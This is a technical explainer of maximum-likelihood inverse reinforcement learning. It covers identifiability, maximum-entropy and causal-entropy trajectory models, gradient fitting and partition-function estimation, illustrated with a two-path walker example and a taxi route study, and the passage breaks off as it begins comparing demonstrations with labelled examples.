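# How Well a Few Demonstrations Determine a Reward in Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning

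## What recovering a reward from demonstrations means

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from records of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observing optimal control could reveal the coefficients of the quadratic cost behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to derive utility functions from observed choices.

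*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two motives for recovering a reward: to teach a machine a skill by demonstrating it, and to find out what reward a natural system optimises. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes two examples of the second motive, a psychologist studying a mouse and a marketer watching visitors to a website. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) lists later uses in robotic assistance, brain-computer interfaces and forecasting human behaviour.

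### The agent and its environment

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. The agent seeks a high total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ may reduce the weight of later rewards.

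A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the agent whose reward we want to infer. It does not include the values of $r$.

In the textbook version, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. Such an agent typically takes one action in each state and never any other. That fits real demonstrators badly, since people vary. It is also awkward mathematically: a small change in the reward usually leaves the best action where it was, until at some point the choice flips. Cao and colleagues therefore work with an agent that earns a bonus for randomness, and the same model underlies the likelihood-based methods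 in the rest of this account. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight $\lambda$ is the temperature. The policy that maximises this sum is the soft-optimal policy, and it has a simple form:

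$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}.$$

The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ now plus the discounted value, entropy bonuses included, of carrying on soft-optimally afterwards. Better actions are likelier, but none has probability zero. Raising $\lambda$ flattens the probabilities, and letting it fall to zero brings back the textbook agent. (Some papers use the inverse temperature $1/\lambda$ instead, so their formulas multiply where this one divides.)

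Only the ratio $Q/\lambda$ enters the formula, so doubling both the rewards and the temperature does not change the agent's behavior. We therefore need to know the temperature to fix the unit of reward. Theoretical work often assumes the temperature is known. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume this in the main results of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and find that a wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

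### Two routes to the shop

This report uses one small example throughout. A walker goes from home to the shop by one of two paths. The meadow path has one stretch of grass and one gate, and the paved path has neither. The walker's only choice is which path to take, made at home. Transitions are deterministic, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

The reward is a weighted count of what the walker meets on the way. Each stretch of grass contributes $\theta_{\text{grass}} = -1.5$ and each gate contributes $\theta_{\text{gate}} = +0.5$, so this walker dislikes grass and rather likes gates. Nothing else carries any reward. The temperature is 1. With only one decision to make, the soft-optimal policy compares the exponentials of the two totals:

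| Path | Grass | Gates | Total reward | Exponential of total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 1 | 1 | −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 | 0.368 | 0.269 |
| Paved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 |

The walker takes the meadow path on about 27 walks in 100. With the same weights, that number would fall to about 12 at a temperature of 0.5 and rise to about 44 at a temperature of 4. An observer sees which path the walker takes each time and wants to learn the weights, which are −1.5 and +0.5.

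### Why want the reward at all

An observer who only wants to reproduce the walker's habits could skip the reward and fit a policy directly to the recorded states and actions, as one would fit any other classifier. This method, called behavioural cloning, is simple and often good enough.

Copying behavior can fail when the surroundings change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where replaying an expert's trajectory would fail because the traffic is different each time. A cloned policy copes with more than a replayed trajectory does, since it responds to the current state, but it was still fitted to the old environment. If someone removes the gate from the meadow path, the cloned policy still sends the walker across the meadow on 27 walks in 100, even though the gate was the only thing the walker liked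 about that path. An observer with the correct weights could recompute the totals and get the new frequency without watching any new walks.

Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique of 1976 in economics. Lucas observed that people's decision rules are responses to the circumstances they face, so a model built from those rules stops being valid when a government changes its policy. Whatever produced the rules might survive the change. Abbeel and Ng describe a similar belief in reinforcement learning, saying that the whole field rests on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This presupposition concerns the true reward, and a reward inferred from demonstrations may not have these properties.

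How much of the reward an observer needs depends on what it is for.

**Imitation in the same environment** needs the least, and may not need the true reward at all. Abbeel and Ng prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, like grass and gates. Suppose the vector of average feature totals for a policy is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. The difference in expected total reward is the weighted sum of the differences in these averages, so it is at most $\epsilon$ for any true weight vector of length at most 1. Their algorithm infers rewards along the way, but the guarantee holds even if those rewards are wrong. In the two-route example, the walker meets an average of 0.269 stretches of grass and 0.269 gates per walk. Any policy that takes the meadow 26.9% of the time has the same averages, and therefore the same expected total reward under every possible pair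 of weights.

**Transfer to a new environment** requires more, because the observer must correctly estimate the parts of the reward that affect choices there. If the gate is removed, the walker's choice depends only on the weight of grass, so knowing the combined weight of grass and gate no longer helps. A different change, such as adding a second gate, would require different information.

**Knowing the reward for its own sake** is the goal of the psychologist with the mouse, and of anyone who wants a readable account of an agent's motives. Does this walker actually like gates? The answer is the sign of one weight. Even here some differences do not matter. Amin and Singh argue that two rewards which lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment are one set of incentives in two notations, like prices in dollars and in cents. In their setting, where the agent is perfectly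 optimal, state rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent in this sense. On that view, knowing the reward comes to much the same thing as being able to transfer it anywhere. (For a soft-optimal agent with a fixed temperature the scale is no longer mere notation, since larger rewards make the agent more consistent.)

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general test. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given use if and only if all the rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. The paper calls the amount of ambiguity that is harmless for a use its ambiguity tolerance. The same data can therefore be adequate for imitation but inadequate for transfer.

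### Data that cannot settle the reward, and data that are too few

An inferred reward can be wrong for two different reasons, which Cao and colleagues separate by splitting the problem into two steps. The first step is to estimate the policy from the demonstrations. In a small environment, this means dividing the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ by the number of times it was in $s$. The second step is to work back from the policy to the reward that produced it.

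Counting choices in a few demonstrations can produce estimation errors. Ten recorded walks might happen to include five meadow walks, or none, and an observer who took either frequency at face value would have the wrong policy. These errors carry over into the reward, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats controlling them as a central difficulty because the reward appears only implicitly in the equations that link it to behaviour. The errors shrink as recordings accumulate, since the estimated frequencies converge on the true ones, provided every state keeps turning up.

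Demonstrations identify a reward, or some feature of it, if an unlimited supply of them would determine it. Two rewards that produce the same policy also produce the same distribution of demonstrations, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. In a single fixed environment, demonstrations do not identify the whole reward, even when the policy is known perfectly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that rewards consistent with the policy can still differ by a quantity that the agent gains on entering a state and gives back on leaving it, and that they can also differ on events that never occur.

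The two problems are easy to confuse in practice because a failure of identification does not look like noise. As the data grow, an algorithm with a built-in rule for choosing among equally good rewards can settle on a stable, precise-looking answer, but that stability comes from the rule.

Russell noted in 1998 that recovering a reward from behaviour is ill-posed, and Ng and Russell made the difficulty exact in 2000. The oldest and most extreme example of non-identification is a constant reward. If the reward is the same number $c$ in every state and for every action, the discounted total over an endless run is $c/(1-\gamma)$ no matter what the agent does. Every behaviour is then optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an observer might record.

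Ng and Russell's theorem, as Amin and Singh state it, covers an agent that always takes a best action and whose reward depends only on the state. List the rewards of the states in a vector $R$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the matrix under the observed policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

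The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality requires that switching to action $a$ for one step never leads, on average, to somewhere better. Setting $R$ to zero turns it into $0 \ge 0$, which holds for any policy in any environment. Amin and Singh conclude that no series of experiments can rule out the zero reward, however many environments the agent passes through. Cao and colleagues mention another odd solution for rewards that depend on the action, which gives the observed action in each state any positive reward and every other action zero.

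The soft-optimal model solves the problem of the constant reward. A soft-optimal agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer any action, so the entropy bonus makes it choose all of them equally often. If the walker's reward were zero everywhere, the meadow would get half the walks instead of 27 in 100. This makes even random behaviour informative. In maze simulations by Villin and colleagues, walls sometimes cut off every goal. In open mazes where this happened, the expert wandered uniformly, which was evidence that all the reachable squares carried the same reward. However, the model still cannot distinguish between rewards that differ in substance but produce identical choices in the environment at hand.

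Villin and colleagues also give a bound in which both problems appear side by side. For their own learning algorithm, which collects $N$ demonstrations across a set of training environments, the loss in a new environment is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + b,$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. The term $C/N$ is estimation error and goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The term $b$ comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveals. It contains no $N$.

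Their experiments suggest that $b$ can be large enough to cancel the advantage of inferring a reward. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, took 100 demonstrations from a simulated soft-optimal expert in one of them, and tested two methods in 1,000 unseen environments. One method inferred a reward and computed a new policy from it for each environment. The other, behavioural cloning, reused its copied policy unchanged. Each method's score was its worst loss in true value across the new environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The method that inferred a reward scored 18.18 and behavioural cloning scored 15.05. In a second group of environments, which differed from one another more unevenly, the scores were 24.36 and 20.01.

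So the method that adapted to each new environment did worse than the one that did not adapt. Villin and colleagues attribute the failure of the inferred reward to the bias term. This fits their finding that methods confined to one environment stopped improving as demonstrations accumulated, an effect that was stronger when the environments differed more. When the environments gave equivalent information about the reward, all the methods performed about equally well. The problems were small and artificial, and the expert followed the model exactly. The features only labelled states and actions, so the model could not apply what it learned about one state to a similar one. A reward built on a few well-chosen features might have transferred better.

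## Writing reward learning as maximum likelihood over trajectories

To infer a reward, an observer needs a way to score candidate rewards against the demonstrations. The usual score is the likelihood, which is the probability that the agent would have produced the recorded trajectories if the candidate were its true reward. Computing it requires a model that gives the probability of each possible trajectory under any reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a model in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls a later version of this model the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

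### From total reward to probability

Suppose first that transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, as in the two-route example. Let $f(\tau)$ be the vector of feature counts along a trajectory, which for the meadow path is one stretch of grass and one gate. Let $\theta$ be the vector of weights, so that the total reward is $R_\theta(\tau) = \theta \cdot f(\tau)$. The model is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R_\theta(\tau')).$$

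The partition function $Z$ adds up the exponentials for every trajectory the agent could have taken from the same start, so that the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.72. (The temperature is 1 here and in the rest of the formulas below. For any other temperature, divide the rewards by it.)

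With the walker's true weights, $Z$ is $0.368 + 1 = 1.368$, and the model gives each path the same probability as the soft-optimal policy did.

The model and the soft-optimal policy agree in longer problems too. Write $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ for the value of being in state $s$ and acting soft-optimally from there on. The soft-optimal policy is then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$, and with deterministic transitions $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities, so the exponents add:

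$$\sum_t \big[r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = R_\theta(\tau) - V(s_0).$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the value after the last step is zero. This leaves the formula above with $Z = \exp(V(s_0))$. An agent that chooses one action at a time, taking into account everything that follows, therefore produces whole trajectories with exactly these probabilities.

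Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula differently, by maximising entropy. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers any imitator that matches the expert's average feature counts, but many distributions over trajectories match the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the counts require. Using Lagrange multipliers to maximise $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, subject to matching the counts and to the probabilities summing to one, gives $\log P(\tau) = \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \text{constant}$. Each reward weight in $\theta$ is the multiplier for one matching constraint.

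The formula is also an energy-based model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) defines such a model by $p(x) = \exp(-E(x))/Z$, where the energy $E$ assigns a number to each possible outcome and lower energy means higher probability. Letting $x$ be a trajectory $\tau$ and setting $E(\tau) = -R_\theta(\tau)$ gives the formula above. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) makes the same identification, treating the energy as the cost that the agent tries to keep low. Reward learning therefore shares a well-known difficulty with other energy-based models. Scoring one trajectory is easy, but computing its probability is hard because $Z$ depends on the scores of all possible trajectories.

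Some earlier methods instead modeled single actions, making an action's probability proportional to the exponential of the best total reward still available after it. Ziebart and colleagues object to this with an example in which three routes of equal reward lead from A to B. One route separates from the others at the first junction, and the other two share a stretch of road before they split. The action-based model gives the first route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. These probabilities change on the return trip because the junctions come in a different order, even though the roads are the same. The trajectory model gives each route one third. The soft-optimal policy does too, because the entropy bonus adds $\log 2$ to the value of taking the shared stretch, which leaves a choice between two routes.

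### The gradient

Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations with average feature counts $\tilde f$. The average log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log P(\tau_i \mid \theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

The derivative of the first term is $\tilde f$. For the second, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_\tau f(\tau)\exp(R_\theta(\tau)) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta) f(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[f],$$

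which is the average feature count the model predicts. Hence

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \tilde f - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f].$$

If every state-action pair has its own weight, the features are visit counts, and the gradient for a pair is its visit count in the demonstrations minus its expected visit count under the model. If a neural network computes the reward, the gradient is the sum over all pairs of this difference times the derivative of the network's output at that pair with respect to the network's parameters.

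Each gradient step raises the weights of features whose counts are higher in the demonstrations than the model predicts, and lowers the weights of those whose counts are lower. The updates stop when the demonstrated and predicted counts match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies to the fitted policy.

With deterministic transitions, the Hessian of the log-likelihood $\ell$ is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts. A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so $\ell$ is concave and every local maximum is global. Any gradient method with sensible step sizes will therefore approach the best attainable likelihood.

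Suppose the observer has five recorded walks, one of them over the meadow. The observer does not know the true weights and starts with them all at zero. Both paths then have total reward 0, so the model gives the meadow path a probability of 0.5, and the expected counts are 0.5 stretches of grass and 0.5 gates per walk. The demonstrations average 0.2 of each.

| | Demonstrated | Expected at zero weights | Gradient | Weight after one step of size 1 |
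|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gate | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

After the step, the meadow's total reward is −0.6 and its probability drops to 0.354. The probability of the five walks in the order recorded rises from 0.031 to 0.062. The next gradient is $0.2 - 0.354 = -0.154$, again for both weights, and the steps keep shrinking as the meadow's probability approaches 0.2. The two gradients are identical because every walk that meets the grass also meets the gate. This walker likes gates, so the gate's weight has moved in the wrong direction.

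### The fitting algorithm

When there are only two trajectories, we can compute the expected counts by listing them both. Listing becomes impractical in larger problems, because twenty successive choices among three actions give about 3.5 billion sequences. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the counts with one backward and one forward sweep through time. The version below uses the soft-optimal values from above and also covers random transitions. It assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities $T$ and that episodes last at most $H$ steps.

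1. Compute the average feature counts $\tilde f$ of the demonstrations, and choose starting weights, for instance zero.
2. Solve for the soft-optimal policy, working backward from the last step. Set $V_{H+1} = 0$, and for $t = H, \dots, 1$ compute
$$Q_t(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a),$$
and set $\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))$.
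3. Compute the expected visits, working forward from the start. Let $D_1(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$, and compute
$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a).$$
4. Add up $D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)$ times the features of $(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions. The result is $\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$.
5. Replace $\theta$ by $\theta + \eta\,(\tilde f - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f])$ for a small step size $\eta$, and go back to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

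The computation in each round grows in proportion to the number of steps times the number of possible transitions, whereas a list of all trajectories would grow exponentially with the number of steps. Step 2 takes most of the computation because it solves a complete planning problem every time the weights change.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The states were over 300,000 road segments, and the actions were 900,000 transitions at intersections. The researchers split location records from 25 drivers, which covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, into about 13,000 trips. They discarded trips that were short, circular or noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The reward had 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Each trip had its own destination and so its own partition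 function, but all trips shared one set of weights.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Trajectory model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, finds weights that make the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a margin. The trajectory model beat it and the other methods by statistically significant but modest amounts. Even a plain fastest-route calculation matched about 72% of the driven route. The test also measured route prediction in the same city, which a wrong set of weights can do well, so it gives little evidence that the 22 learned weights are the drivers' own.

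### Random dynamics

When transitions are random, a trajectory depends on luck as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the formula by the probabilities of the transitions along the way:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \approx \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

They offered this as an approximation for problems where the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

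A change to the two-route example shows how the approximate formula goes wrong. Suppose a farmer tosses a fair coin each morning to put either no gate or two gates on the meadow path, and the walker finds out which only after setting off. The expected number of gates is still one, so with the true weights the meadow's expected total reward is still −1, and a soft-optimal walker still takes it on 26.9% of walks. The approximate formula scores a meadow walk without gates at $\tfrac12 e^{-1.5} = 0.112$, a meadow walk with two gates at $\tfrac12 e^{-0.5} = 0.303$, and the paved path at 1, so the meadow gets 29.3% of walks. Two gates also turn up on 73% of those meadow walks, although the coin is fair, because the formula makes an outcome more likely when its total reward is higher.

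Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, trace the error to the kind of entropy being maximised. Ordinary conditional entropy treats the whole sequence of states as known when the agent picks its first action. A real agent learns each state only on reaching it. They therefore maximise the causal entropy,

$$\sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}),$$

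where the uncertainty about each action takes into account only the states and actions up to that moment. Maximising it subject to matching feature counts gives the recursion in step 2 of the algorithm, which is to say the soft-optimal policy. The difference from the 2008 method is small on paper. The older recursion averages $\exp(V)$ over the possible next states, and the causal one averages $V$. An average of exponentials gives extra weight to the best outcomes, which is where the walker's spurious luck came from. With deterministic transitions there is only one next state to average over and the two methods coincide.

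Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that, among all predictors limited to what the agent could have known at each step, the causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss, provided the feature expectations are correct. The older approach has no such guarantee. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics, using only five demonstrations of 100 time steps from a controller whose hovering they had deliberately degraded with noise. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the demonstrations optimal. The controller learned with causal entropy performed at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. Some of that success was due to the choice of problem, since matching the right averages guarantees it when the cost is quadratic, as it was here.

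Cao and colleagues object more broadly to the simple trajectory formula. They find that it matches the trajectories of a soft-optimal agent if the agent's policy is $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(r(s,a))$, which amounts to a value function that is the same in every state. Such an agent considers only the immediate reward. They conclude that many methods make "the tacit assumption that the demonstrator agent is myopic".

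The farmer's coin helps explain the remark. The approximate formula multiplies the chance of each next state by the exponential of what that state is worth, so it leaves the coin fair only if both outcomes are worth the same. If this must hold for every transition, the agent's decisions no longer depend on the future. But the criticism doesn't apply to every problem. Cao and colleagues compare the formula with an agent that discounts future rewards over an endless run, and with discounting the intermediate values no longer cancel. They do cancel in a deterministic problem with a fixed end and no discounting, and the formula then describes an agent that looks all the way ahead, like the walker in the original two-route example.

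### Computing the partition function, or avoiding it

The backward sweep in step 2 also gives the partition function exactly, as $\exp(V_1(s_0))$ in the deterministic case, which is one reason to prefer the sweep wherever it is feasible. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an exact algorithm learned better rewards than approximate algorithms did and scaled to a large dataset of driver behaviour.

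Even an exact method needs $Z$ to be finite. Ziebart and colleagues point out that when episodes have no maximum length, $Z$ can be infinite even if every reward is negative. For example, suppose an agent can take any number of laps before it stops, choosing between two loops on each lap, each with a reward of −0.5. Each extra lap doubles the number of trajectories and multiplies their exponentials by 0.61, so trajectories with one more lap add 1.21 times as much to the sum, which diverges. Their algorithm uses a long but fixed horizon. For the taxi data, they also counted only a fixed class of reasonably good routes as alternatives, which shortened the computation and excluded most circular driving from the sum.

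Dynamic programming needs a table of states and known transition probabilities. A robot arm with seven continuous joint angles offers no such table. Finn and colleagues describe a sampling method for these cases, called guided cost learning. It draws $m$ trajectories from some other distribution $q$ and uses

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

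Dividing by $q$ corrects for the trajectories that $q$ produces too often or too rarely. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that can produce every trajectory, but it varies widely from batch to batch if $q$ is badly chosen. Suppose $q$ gives the paved path a probability of only 0.1. A sampled paved walk then contributes $1/0.1 = 10$ and a meadow walk contributes $0.368/0.9 = 0.41$, while the true $Z$ is 1.37. About a third of ten-sample batches will contain no paved walk and give an estimate of 0.41. If $q$ instead uses the model's probabilities, 0.731 for the paved path and 0.269 for the meadow, every sample contributes exactly $Z$.

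So the ideal sampler is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Guided cost learning trains $q$ towards this policy, alternating between improving the sampler and updating the reward. It mixes the demonstrations in with the samples so that good trajectories are represented. Finn and colleagues prove that the procedure is equivalent to a special form of generative adversarial network. The sampling policy is the generator, which produces trajectories, and the discriminator, which is built from the reward, learns to tell them from demonstrations.

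Another approach is to leave $Z$ alone. The gradient needs only $\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$, which an observer can estimate by averaging over trajectories drawn from the model, and Dai and Du note that one can draw from an energy-based model without knowing its normalising constant. Langevin sampling does this for continuous trajectories. It starts from an arbitrary trajectory and repeatedly makes the change

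$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla_\tau R_\theta(\tau) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size and $\xi$ is fresh random noise. The first part of the change moves the trajectory towards higher reward and the noise stops it from settling at the top. After many small steps the trajectory is approximately a draw from the model. (In practice one varies the actions and recomputes the states, so that the trajectory stays physically possible.) The weakness is that the steps are small. Finn and colleagues warn that chains of this general kind can take arbitrarily long when the good trajectories form separate groups. If there are two ways round a building, a chain that starts on one side may never find the other, because every path in between runs through the wall.

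Even with sampling, the algorithm has a nested structure in which it must nearly solve the planning problem before each reward update. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng and colleagues (2022) replace this structure with a single loop. They improve the policy by one step, use the still-imperfect policy to take one gradient step on the reward, and repeat. They prove that the procedure converges to a point where the gradient of the likelihood is zero, and they bound how long this takes.

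### Maximum likelihood and the min-max form

Many papers never write down a likelihood. They pose the problem as a contest between a reward and a policy:

$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n R(\tau_i).$$

For a given reward, the inner maximum is the soft-optimal value at the start, which is the highest score any policy could achieve, including the entropy bonus. Subtracting the demonstrations' average reward gives their shortfall from that score, and the outer problem minimises this shortfall over rewards. In a deterministic problem, the soft-optimal value is $\log Z$, so the shortfall is $\log Z - \theta \cdot \tilde f$, which is exactly the negative log-likelihood.

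*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, works out what happens when the dynamics are random. Call the min-max loss $L_{\text{MM}}$ and the negative log-likelihood $L_{\text{ML}}$, both averaged over the demonstrations. Then

$$L_{\text{ML}}(r) = L_{\text{MM}}(r) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t \Big(V(s^i_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s^i_t, a^i_t\big]\Big),$$

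with the draw of the first state counted as a transition too. Each term in the last sum measures luck: how much more the state that followed was worth than the agent could have expected. With deterministic dynamics there is no luck and the two losses are equal on any dataset. With random dynamics the luck averages out to zero over unlimited data, so the two methods still agree there, even if the demonstrator is not soft-optimal. On a finite dataset they differ.

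This difference is easy to see with the farmer's coin if we return to the five walks, start from zero weights, and suppose that the one meadow walk came to two gates.

| | Gradient for grass | Gradient for gate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Min-max, two gates met | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Min-max, no gate met | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

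Each gradient points in the direction that improves the fit. The likelihood depends only on the walker's choice, made when the expected number of gates in the meadow was one. The min-max loss uses the number of gates the walker actually met, so the coin changes the inferred taste for gates. No policy can meet twice as many gates as stretches of grass on average, so in this tiny dataset the counts can never match, and the min-max weights keep growing with each step unless the observer caps them.

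The fitting algorithm given earlier, which subtracts expected counts from raw demonstrated ones, follows the min-max gradient when dynamics are random. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey require that some policy can match the demonstrated counts, and note that this follows if one computes those counts from the observed choices and the known transition probabilities. In the meadow walk, this means recording one gate regardless of how the coin landed.

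The likelihood seems the better choice here, since it is unaffected by luck that carries no information about the walker. Its computational drawback is that the loss can be non-convex when the dynamics are random. The log-probability of an action is $Q - V$, and $Q$ contains the expected value of the next state. With deterministic dynamics, that term cancels against the value of the state that follows, and the resulting loss is convex, meaning that the loss midway between two rewards is never above the average of their losses. With random dynamics, the cancellation is incomplete. Ziebart and colleagues called the log-likelihood for random dynamics non-convex in a 2008 footnote, without giving details. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a worked example.

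The agent starts in state $x$ and makes two choices. Action $a$ always leads to state $y$, and action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. The first choice earns no reward. At the second, action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in state $x$ or $\theta_y$ in state $y$, and action $b$ earns nothing. In the only demonstration, the agent chose $b$, landed in $y$, and then chose $a$.

| $(\theta_x, \theta_y)$ | Negative log-likelihood |
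|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.64 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 |

The loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex. A high $\theta_y$ makes the agent's recorded choice to take the reward in $y$ more likely, but it makes the recorded first choice less likely, because action $a$ would have led to $y$ for certain. The min-max loss, by contrast, is convex in every problem because it is a maximum of functions that are each linear in the reward.

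When the dynamics are random, an observer therefore has to choose between the min-max loss and the likelihood. The min-max loss has no false minima, but minimizing it counts the demonstrator's luck as evidence about the reward, which can make the estimate less accurate when demonstrations are few. The likelihood uses the data better, but a gradient method may stop short of the best fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both as accurate as the data allow and fast enough to run, even in problems with a small table of states.

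## How demonstrations differ from labelled examples

Energy-based models are also common in ordinary supervised learning. In semantic segmentation, for instance, developers can maximise the same kind of likelihood to fit a model that assigns a class such as road, tree or car to every pixel of a photograph. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that segmentation can draw on millions of labels, whereas reward learning usually has only a few demonstrations. They compare learning a reward from so few demonstrations to fitting a probability distribution to a handful of examples, where there is little reason to expect the result to generalise.

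Demonstrations are scarce because collecting them takes a lot of work. To teach a robot to open any door, someone would have to demonstrate opening every type of door knob. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the reward model. Ziebart and colleagues had about 1,850 training trips to fit the 22 weights in their taxi study, which is plenty. Xu and colleagues study neural networks that compute a reward from raw images, and they address the shortage of demonstrations by starting from a reward learned on related tasks.

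If the only difference were quantity, more demonstrations would remove it. But a demonstration also gives a different kind of information from a label.

### What one example conveys

A labelled example pairs an input with its target value. If the walker in the two-route example rated a gate at +0.5, that rating would be a label for the gate's weight, but demonstrations contain no such values.

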